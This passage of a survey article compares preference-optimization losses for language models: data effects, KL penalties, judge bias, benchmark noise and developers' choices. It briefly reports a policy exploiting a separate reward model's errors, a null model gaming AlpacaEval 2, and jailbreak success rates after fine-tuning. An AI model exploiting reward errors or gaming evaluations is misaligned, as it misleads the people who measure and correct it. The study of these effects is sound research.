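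Lanchantin and colleagues also made several changes to the online loss for mathematics, none of which made a substantial difference. They added a fine-tuning term, averaged DPO's loss over every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, and combined that average with GRPO's loss.

A model's own responses are not always better. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025, a different team from the one behind RPO) ran DPO on either UltraFeedback's stored responses or each model's own, and used the same preference model to label both. The table shows how the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score changed after one round.

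| Starting model | Stored responses | Own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, fine-tuned only | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

The Phi-2 changes are small enough to be noise, but the reversal for Zephyr is too large to be. After one round on stored responses, Zephyr gained another 12.5 points from training on its own responses and only 3.0 from training on more stored ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and benefits from its own responses once it can write good ones. This seems plausible, since comparing two poor answers reveals little about what a good one looks like.

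Online training can also go wrong if the reward model is unreliable. In the cross-lingual experiments of *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO improved on the baseline within 200 steps, while online DPO stayed close to the baseline throughout. *CroCo* attributes this to using a reward model separate from the policy, whose errors the policy learns to exploit. But Lanchantin and colleagues also used a separate reward model for chat and saw large gains, so the deciding factor is probably the reward model's accuracy on the task.

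### Different preference data, same loss

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) kept DPO and its settings fixed and varied the preference data across five public datasets. One dataset is called ORPO, but every run used the DPO loss. The table shows scores, in percent, for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

| Preference data | Average of 14 tests | Instruction following | Science questions | School mathematics | Code |
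|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 72.5 | 55.0 | 76.2 | 57.9 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 80.4 | 57.9 | 79.5 | 67.2 |
| ORPO dataset | 52.1 | 71.7 | 56.9 | 82.0 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 71.6 | 56.9 | 78.5 | 61.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 73.9 | 54.5 | 76.9 | 59.2 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 69.9 | 45.1 | 76.4 | 70.7 |

The averages differ by only 3.8 points, and by 2.5 for a Qwen model of similar size, but larger effects cancel out within them. Training on code preferences raised the code score by 12.8 points and lowered the science score by 9.9. On four individual tests in the table, scores from the best and worst datasets differ by 6 to 13 points. The four tuned pairwise losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues compared at 8 billion parameters gave results within 1.5 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2.

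That comparison is indirect, because the two studies used different tests. The datasets also differ in size, and HelpSteer's poor results may partly reflect its small size. However, with the data held fixed, scores on school mathematics differed by up to 15.7 points across Li's 20 losses, a larger gap than any in the table. Much of that gap probably came from SimPO's unsuitable settings, but it shows that good data can't make up for a badly tuned loss.

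Experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues allow a more direct comparison. Online DPO scored 58.7% on MATH500 after training on mathematics problems but 35.0% after training on chat prompts, below the model's starting score of 47.4%. Switching from DPO to GRPO on the mathematics problems changed the score by 0.6 points. The chat runs also used a different source of reward, so the 24-point gap reflects differences in both the prompts and the reward.

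Some of the effect of data may come from the labels. When Djuhera and colleagues scored the responses with a separate reward model, its scores matched only 70% to 80% of the labels in every dataset except the code one. A mismatch doesn't prove the label is wrong, and some pairs are nearly identical. Still, they used these scores, along with ratings of the prompts, to select pairs from all five datasets. Their mixture was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and gave better results on key benchmarks.

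### What a different penalty does to diversity

RLHF usually penalizes the reverse KL divergence, which is averaged over the policy's own responses, so a response the policy never produces adds nothing to the penalty. If the reference model produces each of two responses half the time, a policy that drops one of them incurs a penalty of 0.69 times the coefficient beta, which a modest gain in reward can outweigh. Under the forward KL divergence, the penalty for dropping one is infinite.

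The two penalties have quite different optima when rewards are far apart. Suppose the rewards for these two responses differ by 1 point and beta is 0.1. The best policy writes the worse response 0.005% of the time under the reverse penalty and 4.8% under the forward penalty. If the rewards differ by only 0.1, the figures are 27% and 29%. So the forward penalty mainly keeps responses from disappearing, while still allowing the better response about 95% of the probability in the first case.

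Reverse KL doesn't cause this concentration by itself. Its optimum keeps equally rewarded responses in the same proportions as the reference model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward concentration to maximizing average reward. The KL penalty opposes that pressure, but a low beta weakens the penalty, as *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. Preference labels can add to the pressure, because annotators tend to favor text to which a base model already assigns high probability. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), even a perfectly estimated reward can then favor conventional responses.

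Experiments on this have produced conflicting results. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) compares penalties in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and measures diversity by Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Without a penalty, Llama's Pass@k collapsed on both the training task and different tasks. With reverse KL, Pass@k stayed high on the training task but was even lower on different tasks than with no penalty. Forward KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two directions of KL, held up well on both.

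*RSPO* (2025) reports the opposite for chat models that improve by competing with copies of themselves. Reverse KL increased the diversity of responses the most, as measured by Self-BLEU, which counts overlapping phrases among them. Forward KL gave slightly less diversity, possibly because the method had to clip extreme values to keep training stable. The paper suggests that reverse KL can preserve variety if the reference model already favors several kinds of response.

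The two results may be compatible, because the studies differ in their tasks, measures and training methods. Solving a problem in at least one of many attempts is also a different goal from varying the wording of a chat response. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers another reason for mixed results. It shows that a KL penalty preserves useful variety when the starting model is capable, but can limit how much a weak one improves.

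Changing the penalty may also come too late to prevent a loss of diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites measurements in which some model families lost most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. It also reports that some models' outputs are more varied than the text they should match.

### When people disagree

A single set of scores can't represent two groups that want different things. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study this by giving each person a separate Bradley-Terry formula. A person who values two responses at $u(A)$ and $u(B)$, on a scale from 0 to 1, prefers A with probability

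$$\sigma\big(\kappa\,(u(A)-u(B))\big)$$

where $\kappa$ measures how reliably people choose what they value more. Suppose $\kappa$ is 10 and the population consists of two groups.

| | Share | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Overall, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 99%. As in the earlier example where DPO and Nash-MD disagreed, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first when all pairs are equally common, while a Nash equilibrium method with no limit on drift trains the model to always write A. The Bradley-Terry fit predicts that B beats A 57% of the time, although most people chose A.

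In this case the Bradley-Terry fit makes the better choice, because B has the higher average value. If group 1 valued B at 0.2 instead of 0.5, the share preferring B to C would fall to 93%, the other two percentages would barely change, and each method would make the same choice as before. But B's average value would then be 0.52, so the Nash method's choice, A, would be better. Comparisons record which response a person prefers but not by how much, so neither method can reliably distinguish these two populations.

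Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the trained policy's average value. In their analysis, DPO and RLHF have the same distortion.

| Method | No limit on drift | Limit on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about $\kappa/2$ | about $\kappa/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about $\kappa$, at most of order $\kappa^2$ | at least exponential in $\kappa$ |

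When each person supplies only one comparison, Nash learning guarantees a distortion of about $\kappa/2$, which is the best any method can guarantee. When $\kappa$ is 10, this means it achieves at least roughly a fifth of the best achievable average value. When training limits drift, RLHF's distortion can even be infinite if developers choose the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing them independently.

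These are worst cases for one prompt, with unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible policy. They don't imply that Nash learning does better for a typical population, and in the first example it does worse. When one set of scores fits everyone and nothing limits drift, the two approaches have the same optimum. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves this for a wide class of objectives based on win rates.

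Zhang and Ranganath also report the main evidence that a better rule for combining preferences may not help much. In their experiments, methods that optimize win rates directly, a class that includes RLHF and Nash learning, did worse than their theoretical advantages suggested because they were hard to optimize. How well a run optimized its objective predicted performance better than design choices that change the optimum did.

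### Can the objective affect safety?

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it easier to misuse. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training objective affects this. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and several other models on tasks such as school mathematics, using six objectives: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with a KL penalty, DPO, ORPO, conditional fine-tuning and inoculation prompting. Conditional fine-tuning puts a marker such as "safe" before each prompt. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behavior to some training prompts, so that the model associates the behavior with the request.

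One study measured how often five standard jailbreak prompts succeeded in getting harmful answers from models trained with different objectives. After 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, the results were similar across objectives. Between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens, the results diverged. Attacks succeeded more and more often after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and least often after ORPO.

A second measure was how often the model gave answers typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy. These answers had clearly increased by 400,000 to 800,000 tokens with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting, but did not change significantly at any token budget with ORPO or the KL penalty.

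The ORPO model was robust to attacks, but it solved fewer mathematics problems than the model trained with inoculation prompting. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics training, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the problems, and attacks on it succeeded 8.7% of the time. The model trained with inoculation prompting solved 73.5%, and attacks on it succeeded 9.3% of the time.

The averages across all training budgets fit the paper's conclusions less well. For models trained on mathematics, they were as follows:

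| Objective | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| ORPO | 6.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5% |
| DPO | 9.1% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 11.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, the KL penalty substantially reduces vulnerability, but it has the worst average here. An advantage might appear only in longer runs, although the objectives supposedly differ little in short ones. On the other three datasets, all six averages were within 1.6 points of each other, which is less than the margin of error on any one average.

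The training data also differed slightly between objectives. DPO and ORPO trained on pairs in which the rejected response was unsafe, so they received safety information that plain supervised fine-tuning did not. The fairest comparison is therefore between ORPO and DPO, where ORPO's lead on mathematics is just outside the noise. Even this comparison may be weak evidence about standard DPO, because the formula that Vennemeyer and colleagues give for DPO has no reference model. If their code matches the formula, the main difference between ORPO and their DPO is ORPO's fine-tuning term, which could be what limits the drift. All the runs also used LoRA, and training all of a model's weights might give different results.

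### Does dividing by length make responses shorter?

Suppose training raises the log probability of every token in a preferred response by 0.02. A 500-token response gains 10 in total and a 100-token response gains 2, so the long response widens the margin more in a loss that uses totals, such as DPO. With length normalization, as in SimPO, both gain 0.02. Normalization also divides each token's gradient by the response's length, which weakens the incentive to write long preferred responses. But it also weakens the penalty on long rejected responses, so the net effect on length isn't obvious from the formula.

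Lanchantin and colleagues found GRPO less stable with length normalization. They suggest that the normalization may bias a model toward short responses, and they noticed a similar tendency when they added a length-normalized fine-tuning term to DPO. They don't report how much response length changed in either case.

Other parts of training changed response length a great deal even when normalization stayed the same. In the same study, chat responses grew longer because the reward model scored longer responses higher, while answers to math problems could become drastically shorter if training never updated the reference model. In the Zephyr experiments by Sun and colleagues, one round of DPO raised the average response length from 824 characters to 1,903 when training used stored data, but only to 1,278 when it used the model's own responses.

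## Why do reported improvements often disappear on retesting?

A new loss can beat DPO in one paper and only tie with it in the next, even if both papers calculated their results correctly. The first paper may have given the new loss better settings than DPO, used a judge that rewards style, or run each method too few times to distinguish a real gain from chance. It may also have reported only the best results, though this is mostly conjecture for preference losses.

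### A tuned method against an untuned one

DPO's results depend heavily on beta and on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with 10 to 18 combinations of the two settings at each size. Each trained model received an Elo rating based on a judge model's comparisons of its chat responses with those of other models. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a single comparison.

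At 4 billion parameters, the best combination rated about 295 points above the worst, which implies an 84.5% win rate between them. DPO gained 176 points over the fine-tuned model it started from, or a 73.3% win rate. The worst combinations left the model below its starting point.

A researcher could produce an apparent improvement without changing the loss. If someone renamed DPO, searched for its best settings, and compared it with ordinary DPO at a setting whose rating is halfway between the best and the worst, the renamed loss would lead by about 148 rating points and win 70% of comparisons. That is nearly as large as DPO's gain over fine-tuning. A different loss that was only as good as DPO would show the same lead if it were tested this way.

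An improvement can disappear on retesting even if the baseline used settings from an earlier paper. Mahadik and colleagues tried the same nine combinations of settings on two public preference datasets, Dolci and UltraFeedback, and averaged the results over eleven benchmarks. At 0.6 billion parameters, one combination was best on both datasets. At 8 and 14 billion, the best combination for each dataset was the worst of the nine for the other. Each combination had only one training run, so luck may have exaggerated the reversal.

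Researchers who do tune the baseline can still tune it badly, for example by picking the settings with the lowest loss on held-out preference pairs, which requires no generated text and no judge. Mahadik and colleagues found that this validation loss barely predicted benchmark results. Its rank correlation was 0.18 with chat benchmarks and 0.10 with tests that have fixed answers, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. On the chat benchmarks, the lowest-loss settings scored, on average, 62% of the way down from the best result to the worst, and at 0.6 billion parameters they scored worst of all.

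Part of the problem is that DPO's loss depends on beta. A model with a margin of 5 on a pair has a loss of 0.474 if beta is 0.1 and 0.668 if beta is 0.01, although its responses are the same. But even when comparing learning rates at a fixed beta, the correlation between loss and overall benchmark results ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on the size of the model.

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, found that Mistral 7B's training curves and validation results looked alike across settings, while its MT-Bench scores varied sharply. Of the beta values they tried for DPO, only 0.01 did fairly well, and some left the model below its fine-tuned starting point. They give this sensitivity as a reason for a new loss, RMiPO, which adjusts SimPO's target lead $\gamma$ for each pair.

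A loss that needs little tuning would be useful. Each DPO run by Mahadik and colleagues at 8 billion parameters took about 105 GPU-hours, so testing nine settings for each of eight losses would take around 7,600 GPU-hours. But a new loss can beat an untuned baseline because it needs less tuning, even if it wouldn't produce a better model than a tuned baseline. SimPO may be an example, because its lead over DPO was much smaller in the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, who tuned DPO more thoroughly.

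### Judges that reward style

Most papers on preference losses use AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard or MT-Bench, all of which have a language model judge the responses. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judge models to rate Arena-Hard responses on five criteria as well as overall. The table shows how closely each criterion's ratings tracked the overall score across models, averaged over four judges.

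| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The striking figure for style doesn't prove that style decides the verdict, because the same judge gave both ratings and its style rating may just repeat its overall impression.

In a second, more convincing experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered one model's responses and had a judge score them again. Making the responses sarcastic cut the score by 96%, and compressing them as far as possible cut it by 63%. Changing one important fact in every response cut it by only 13%. The alterations differ in size, since sarcasm affects a whole response and the factual change affects one claim. Still, a score that drops by only 13% when every response contains a serious error is a poor measure of accuracy.

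This matters for preference losses because training can raise a judge's score without improving much else. Feuer and colleagues tested three fine-tuned Llama 3 8B models before and after DPO. The models' Arena-Hard scores rose by 8.1, 22.8 and 4.6 points, while their scores on tests of world knowledge fell by 1.0, 1.8 and 1.8. Safety improved clearly in only one model, and the changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. A paper that reported only Arena-Hard would have shown a large gain for all three models.

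The organizations that run these benchmarks have corrected some of this. AlpacaEval 2 now has a length-controlled win rate, which most of the studies described above use. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) added "style control" to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Style control adjusts the ranking for an answer's length, headers, bold text and lists. With it, Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third place on hard prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. It seems to have since become the default, as an August 2025 entry in LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists the search ranking as an exception. Version 2.0 of Arena-Hard has 500 new hard prompts, 250 creative-writing prompts and an option for style control, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*.

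Correcting for length and formatting leaves other weaknesses in place. Zheng, Pang and colleagues, in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, showed that a "null model", which gives the same response to every prompt, could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) reports that judges' automatic rankings also become much less accurate when the models perform similarly. Two models usually do if they share a starting point and training data and differ only in the loss, which is the comparison that researchers on preference losses most need to make. Using a second judge helps a little, though even strong agreement can't rule out a bias that both judges share. The two judges that Mahadik and colleagues used ranked DPO settings in nearly the same order for models of 1.7 billion parameters and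 up (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98), but disagreed at 0.6 billion (−0.27).

### Gains that come from luck

The best-documented case of chance being mistaken for progress comes from mathematical reasoning. In early 2025, many groups used GRPO and similar reinforcement learning methods to improve small reasoning models. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested the published models under one set of conditions.

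A popular test in this area, AIME'24, has only 30 competition problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Models also choose their words partly at random, so the same model's score varies from run to run. DeepSeek's R1-Distill 1.5B, the starting point for many of the published models, averaged 28.7% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If it were run twice, the two scores would differ by more than 5 points nearly half the time.

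That noise comes from testing alone, and retraining a model with a different seed adds more. In Li's experiment, DPO's scores on a much larger test had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between training runs. Hardware also affects scores. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran one model on five computing clusters, its AIME'24 score differed by up to 8 points.

The table shows some of their results, in percent and averaged over ten attempts. AIME'25 is the following year's competition.

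| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill 1.5B (starting point)** | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| **Qwen2.5 Math 7B (starting point)** | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks for their three models. On retesting, the largest gain on AIME'24 was 2.6 points, well within the noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that DeepScaleR was the only model trained from R1-Distill 1.5B that improved robustly.

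This verdict is a little harsh. The study's main figure compares each model's average with the spread of the baseline's individual attempts, which is 4.8 points. An average of ten attempts is much more precise than one attempt, and the baseline's average has a standard error of 1.5 points. FastCuRL's gain of 7.6 points on AIME'24 is nearly four times the standard error of the difference, and FastCuRL did about as well as DeepScaleR on the study's four other mathematics tests. So at least two of the published methods seem to have produced a real gain.

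A real gain may be confined to one test. LIMR gained 10.0 points on AIME'24 but lost 0.9 on AIME'25, and Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on AIME'24 but only 0.1 on AIME'25. Averaging over more attempts at AIME'24 wouldn't have revealed this, because the gain there was probably real. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such results to overfitting.

Some larger gains survived retesting. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model, scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on AIME'25, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from. The main change was in the training data.

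### Results that nobody reports

Noise is more misleading when researchers can choose which results to publish. Suppose a group invents ten versions of a loss, all as good as DPO, and trains one model with each. If scores vary between runs as much as DPO's did in Li's experiment, the best of the ten will score about 3.5 points above DPO's true average. A paper that describes only this version would report a gain of about 3.5 points, and a careful retest would find no gain.

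*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes undisclosed private testing and selective score reporting on Chatbot Arena. A newsletter item, *Alibaba outdoes itself with latest open models*, summarizes the study's best-known finding, that Meta privately tested 27 model variants before releasing Llama 4 and revealed only the best one's score. Chatbot Arena disputed the study, saying it contained inaccuracies and "questionable analysis". If 27 equally good variants each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

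A related incident is undisputed. LMArena, the organization behind Chatbot Arena, said that the Llama 4 model on its site was a version customized for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena said it was updating its policies as a result. Since September 2025, it has marked scores from anonymous pre-release testing as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version.

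These cases concern companies promoting products. For papers that introduce preference losses, the evidence of selective reporting is indirect. Nearly all of them report a gain, a small training run takes about an hour, and readers can't see the runs that researchers left out. These facts make selection plausible but don't show how common it is. Selection also doesn't require dishonesty. A researcher who keeps adjusting a formula until its AlpacaEval 2 score goes up has selected a result, even if the final paper describes every step accurately.

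The choice of tests is easier to check. Feuer and colleagues point out that several papers claim in their abstracts to improve reasoning or reduce harm, but report mostly or only scores from judge models. Their examples include the papers that introduced SimPO and ORPO.

### Earlier fields had the same problem

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to produce images by training one network to fool another. By 2018, researchers had proposed many alternative losses for them, much as they later did for DPO. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) compared several of these losses using the same tuning budget for each. Most reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and there was no evidence that any of them consistently beat the original GAN.

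Reported improvements also shrank on retesting in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers had claimed large improvements over the field's oldest losses. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) trained the same network with old and new losses, using proper tuning, and found that the improvements were marginal at best.

In deep reinforcement learning, the main problem was noise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained one algorithm many times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. When the researchers compared algorithms that really were different, the results changed with the task and even with whose code they used. The study therefore undermined existing rankings,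 but it did not show which algorithm was best.

Some of the reported improvement in optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into updates, survived retesting. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW, the standard choice, as carefully as its rivals. The rivals' advantage in training speed was smaller than reported, but Muon and other optimizers that treat each weight matrix as a unit were still faster than AdamW. Their lead shrank as models grew.

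Hochlehnert and colleagues list three more areas in which well-tuned simple baselines beat newer methods: continual learning, active learning and test-time adaptation. Preference losses probably have the same problem. But a field full of inflated claims can also contain a method that works, as Muon shows.

### Could the retests be missing something?

Defenders of a new loss can object that retests mostly use small models and a few benchmarks, so they could miss a gain that appears only in larger models or in behavior nobody measured. There is good evidence for the concern about model size. When Mahadik and colleagues ranked nine DPO settings by chat performance, the rankings at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters agreed with each other, and so did those at 4, 8 and 14 billion. Every correlation between the two groups was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72. Results from small models might also be misleading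 about losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues would have missed most of the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses on AlpacaEval 2 if they had tested only their 3-billion-parameter model.

A loss that gains nothing on mathematics could still help with something else. Mahadik and colleagues used seven tests with fixed answers, covering science, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following. How well a DPO setting did on one test was barely related to how well it did on another, with average correlations between −0.10 and 0.27 at the five model sizes. Retests are also noisy, and some, like Li's comparison of 20 losses, can detect only gaps of several points.

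Using a larger model can reduce a new method's advantage as easily as increase it. Muon's advantage shrank with model size, and in the comparison by Sun and colleagues, SimPO's slight lead over DPO became a slight deficit with the larger model. Feuer and colleagues also note that researchers often demonstrate new preference methods only on small models. If a paper claims a gain at 7 billion parameters and a fair retest at that size finds none, a possible gain at 70 billion doesn't support the original claim. It is a new claim, and testing it would require training the larger models.

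## Which objectives have model developers adopted, and why?

Developers who publish their methods have mostly used DPO on stored preference pairs, often with an added term or with log probabilities divided by length. Since 2025, several have shifted most of this stage of training to reinforcement learning, usually a modified GRPO, and kept DPO as a smaller step before or after it. Few developers tuned the competing losses equally, so their choices are weaker evidence about the losses than they might seem.

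### DPO with a small addition

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) was an early adopter of DPO for large models. Its paper *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) reports that DPO trained the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 stably and without the engineering complexity of PPO. DPO also made the model's answers longer and significantly lowered its scores on a multilingual test.

Meta used DPO for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta also explored PPO but found that DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The paper has no table of this comparison, so readers can't judge how large the difference was or how well Meta tuned PPO. Meta still trained a reward model to select responses for fine-tuning, so DPO replaced only the reinforcement learning.

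Meta set beta to 0.1 and made two changes to the loss. First, it excluded formatting tokens from it, such as the one that ends a response, because it had seen models repeat themselves or stop abruptly. Both responses in a pair contain these tokens, so DPO trains the model to make them both more and less likely. Second, Meta added a fine-tuning term on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2, partly to keep that response from becoming less likely.

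How much the fine-tuning term matters depends on whether it sums or averages over tokens, which Meta doesn't specify. When training starts, DPO pushes the preferred response's log probability up and the rejected one's down with equal strength (0.05). Adding a summed fine-tuning term makes the upward push five times as strong as the downward one, while adding an averaged term makes it only about 1% stronger for a 284-token response, the average length in Meta's preference data.

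NVIDIA added a similar fine-tuning term to DPO when it trained Nemotron-4 340B. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how both responses lost probability as the margin between them grew, even when the preferred response was good. NVIDIA tried beta values from 0.0003 to 0.003, the largest of which was about 33 times smaller than Meta's. Two developers can therefore both report using DPO with a fine-tuning term but train their models quite differently.

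### Variants chosen after an internal comparison

Ai2 compared several objectives for Tülu 3 and published the scores in *Tulu 3* (2024). It chose length-normalized DPO, which divides each response's log ratio to the reference model by the response's length. In the running example, summary A has a log ratio of 1 and is 50 tokens long, while summary B has a log ratio of $-4$ and is 40 tokens long, so the normalized margin is $1/50 - (-4/40) = 0.12$. Ai2's beta of 5 scales this to 0.6, close to the 0.5 that ordinary DPO gives with a beta of 0.1.

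All the runs in the table started from the same early version of Tülu 3 and used UltraFeedback. The scores are averages over Ai2's tests.

| Objective | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Only length-normalized DPO beat the starting model, but it was tried with six settings and plain DPO with only one. The winning run also made one pass through the data, while the plain DPO run made three. With three passes and otherwise identical settings, length-normalized DPO scored 53.4, which is 3.9 points lower than with one pass. That difference is larger than the winning run's 2.1-point lead over plain DPO, so a single-pass run of plain DPO might have closed the gap.

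Ai2 favored DPO over PPO because DPO required less computing. In a later comparison, PPO scored slightly lower than DPO and took about 28 hours on two nodes, while DPO took 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much computing. Ai2 acknowledged that more tuning might have improved PPO.

Other choices mattered at least as much as the loss. Replacing UltraFeedback with Ai2's own preference data added 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 for the 70-billion-parameter model. In another test at 70 billion parameters, lowering the learning rate added 3.2 points on the same data.

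Hugging Face chose anchored preference optimization (APO) for its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3. The release post, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), describes APO as more stable than DPO and mentions higher scores in internal tests, without giving figures. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* adds that a version called APO-zero raised the IFEval score by 15 to 20 points and did best overall on tests outside the training domain. The IFEval gain is relative to the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show how much better APO-zero was than DPO. Hugging Face also picked the loss first and tuned beta and the learning rate afterwards. (The playbook describes the effect of beta backwards.)

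In tests by Gorbatovski and colleagues, APO-zero, a pointwise loss, trailed DPO on AlpacaEval 2 slightly at 3 billion parameters and clearly at 8 billion. It may therefore not suit models larger than SmolLM3.

NVIDIA developed RPO, a variant of DPO, because DPO widens the margin between the preferred and rejected responses even when the rejected one is nearly as good. The table shows Nemotron-4 340B's scores after successive stages of training.

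| Test | Fine-tuning | DPO | First round of RPO | Third round of RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 92.3 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 73.2 |
| MT-Bench | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.22 |

RPO's large jump on IFEval could have come from the data or the extra training rather than the new objective. RPO started from the DPO-trained model and used 300,000 examples, compared with DPO's 160,000, and NVIDIA reports no run that continued DPO on the larger dataset. In later controlled tests by Sun and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, RPO with the same distance function did no better than DPO.

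### The move to reinforcement learning

NVIDIA then moved gradually from preference losses to reinforcement learning. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) covers three models. The smallest, Nano, went through two rounds of offline RPO. Super, with 49 billion parameters, went through two rounds of online RPO, which raised its Arena-Hard score from 69.1 to 88.1. Ultra, with 253 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on scientific reasoning, where another model checked its answers against known solutions. NVIDIA added this step because Ultra had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and could not surpass it by imitation alone. The run took about 140,000 GPU-hours. NVIDIA didn't repeat it for the smaller models because resources were limited and imitation had worked better for small models in early tests.

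By the end of 2025, GRPO was central to NVIDIA's training. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a single GRPO run covering mathematics, code, chat and tool use. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a separate RLHF stage follows, so preferences still shape the model through a reward model. NVIDIA also used GRPO for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and for the smaller model in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), where training on simulated tools raised a tool-use score from about 48 to 56.

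NVIDIA still uses DPO in at least one model. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a model for text, images and video that went through a preference stage before reinforcement learning. The loss combines DPO with BCO, a pointwise loss that classifies responses as good or bad. The labels are based on whether an answer to a visual task was correct rather than on anyone's preferences.

Ai2 also added reinforcement learning without dropping DPO. For the models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), it tried five DPO learning rates and then applied reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For *Olmo 3* (2025), it used a modified GRPO that no longer divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division affects GRPO's optimum, so a model described as "trained with GRPO" may have been trained on a different objective from the published one.

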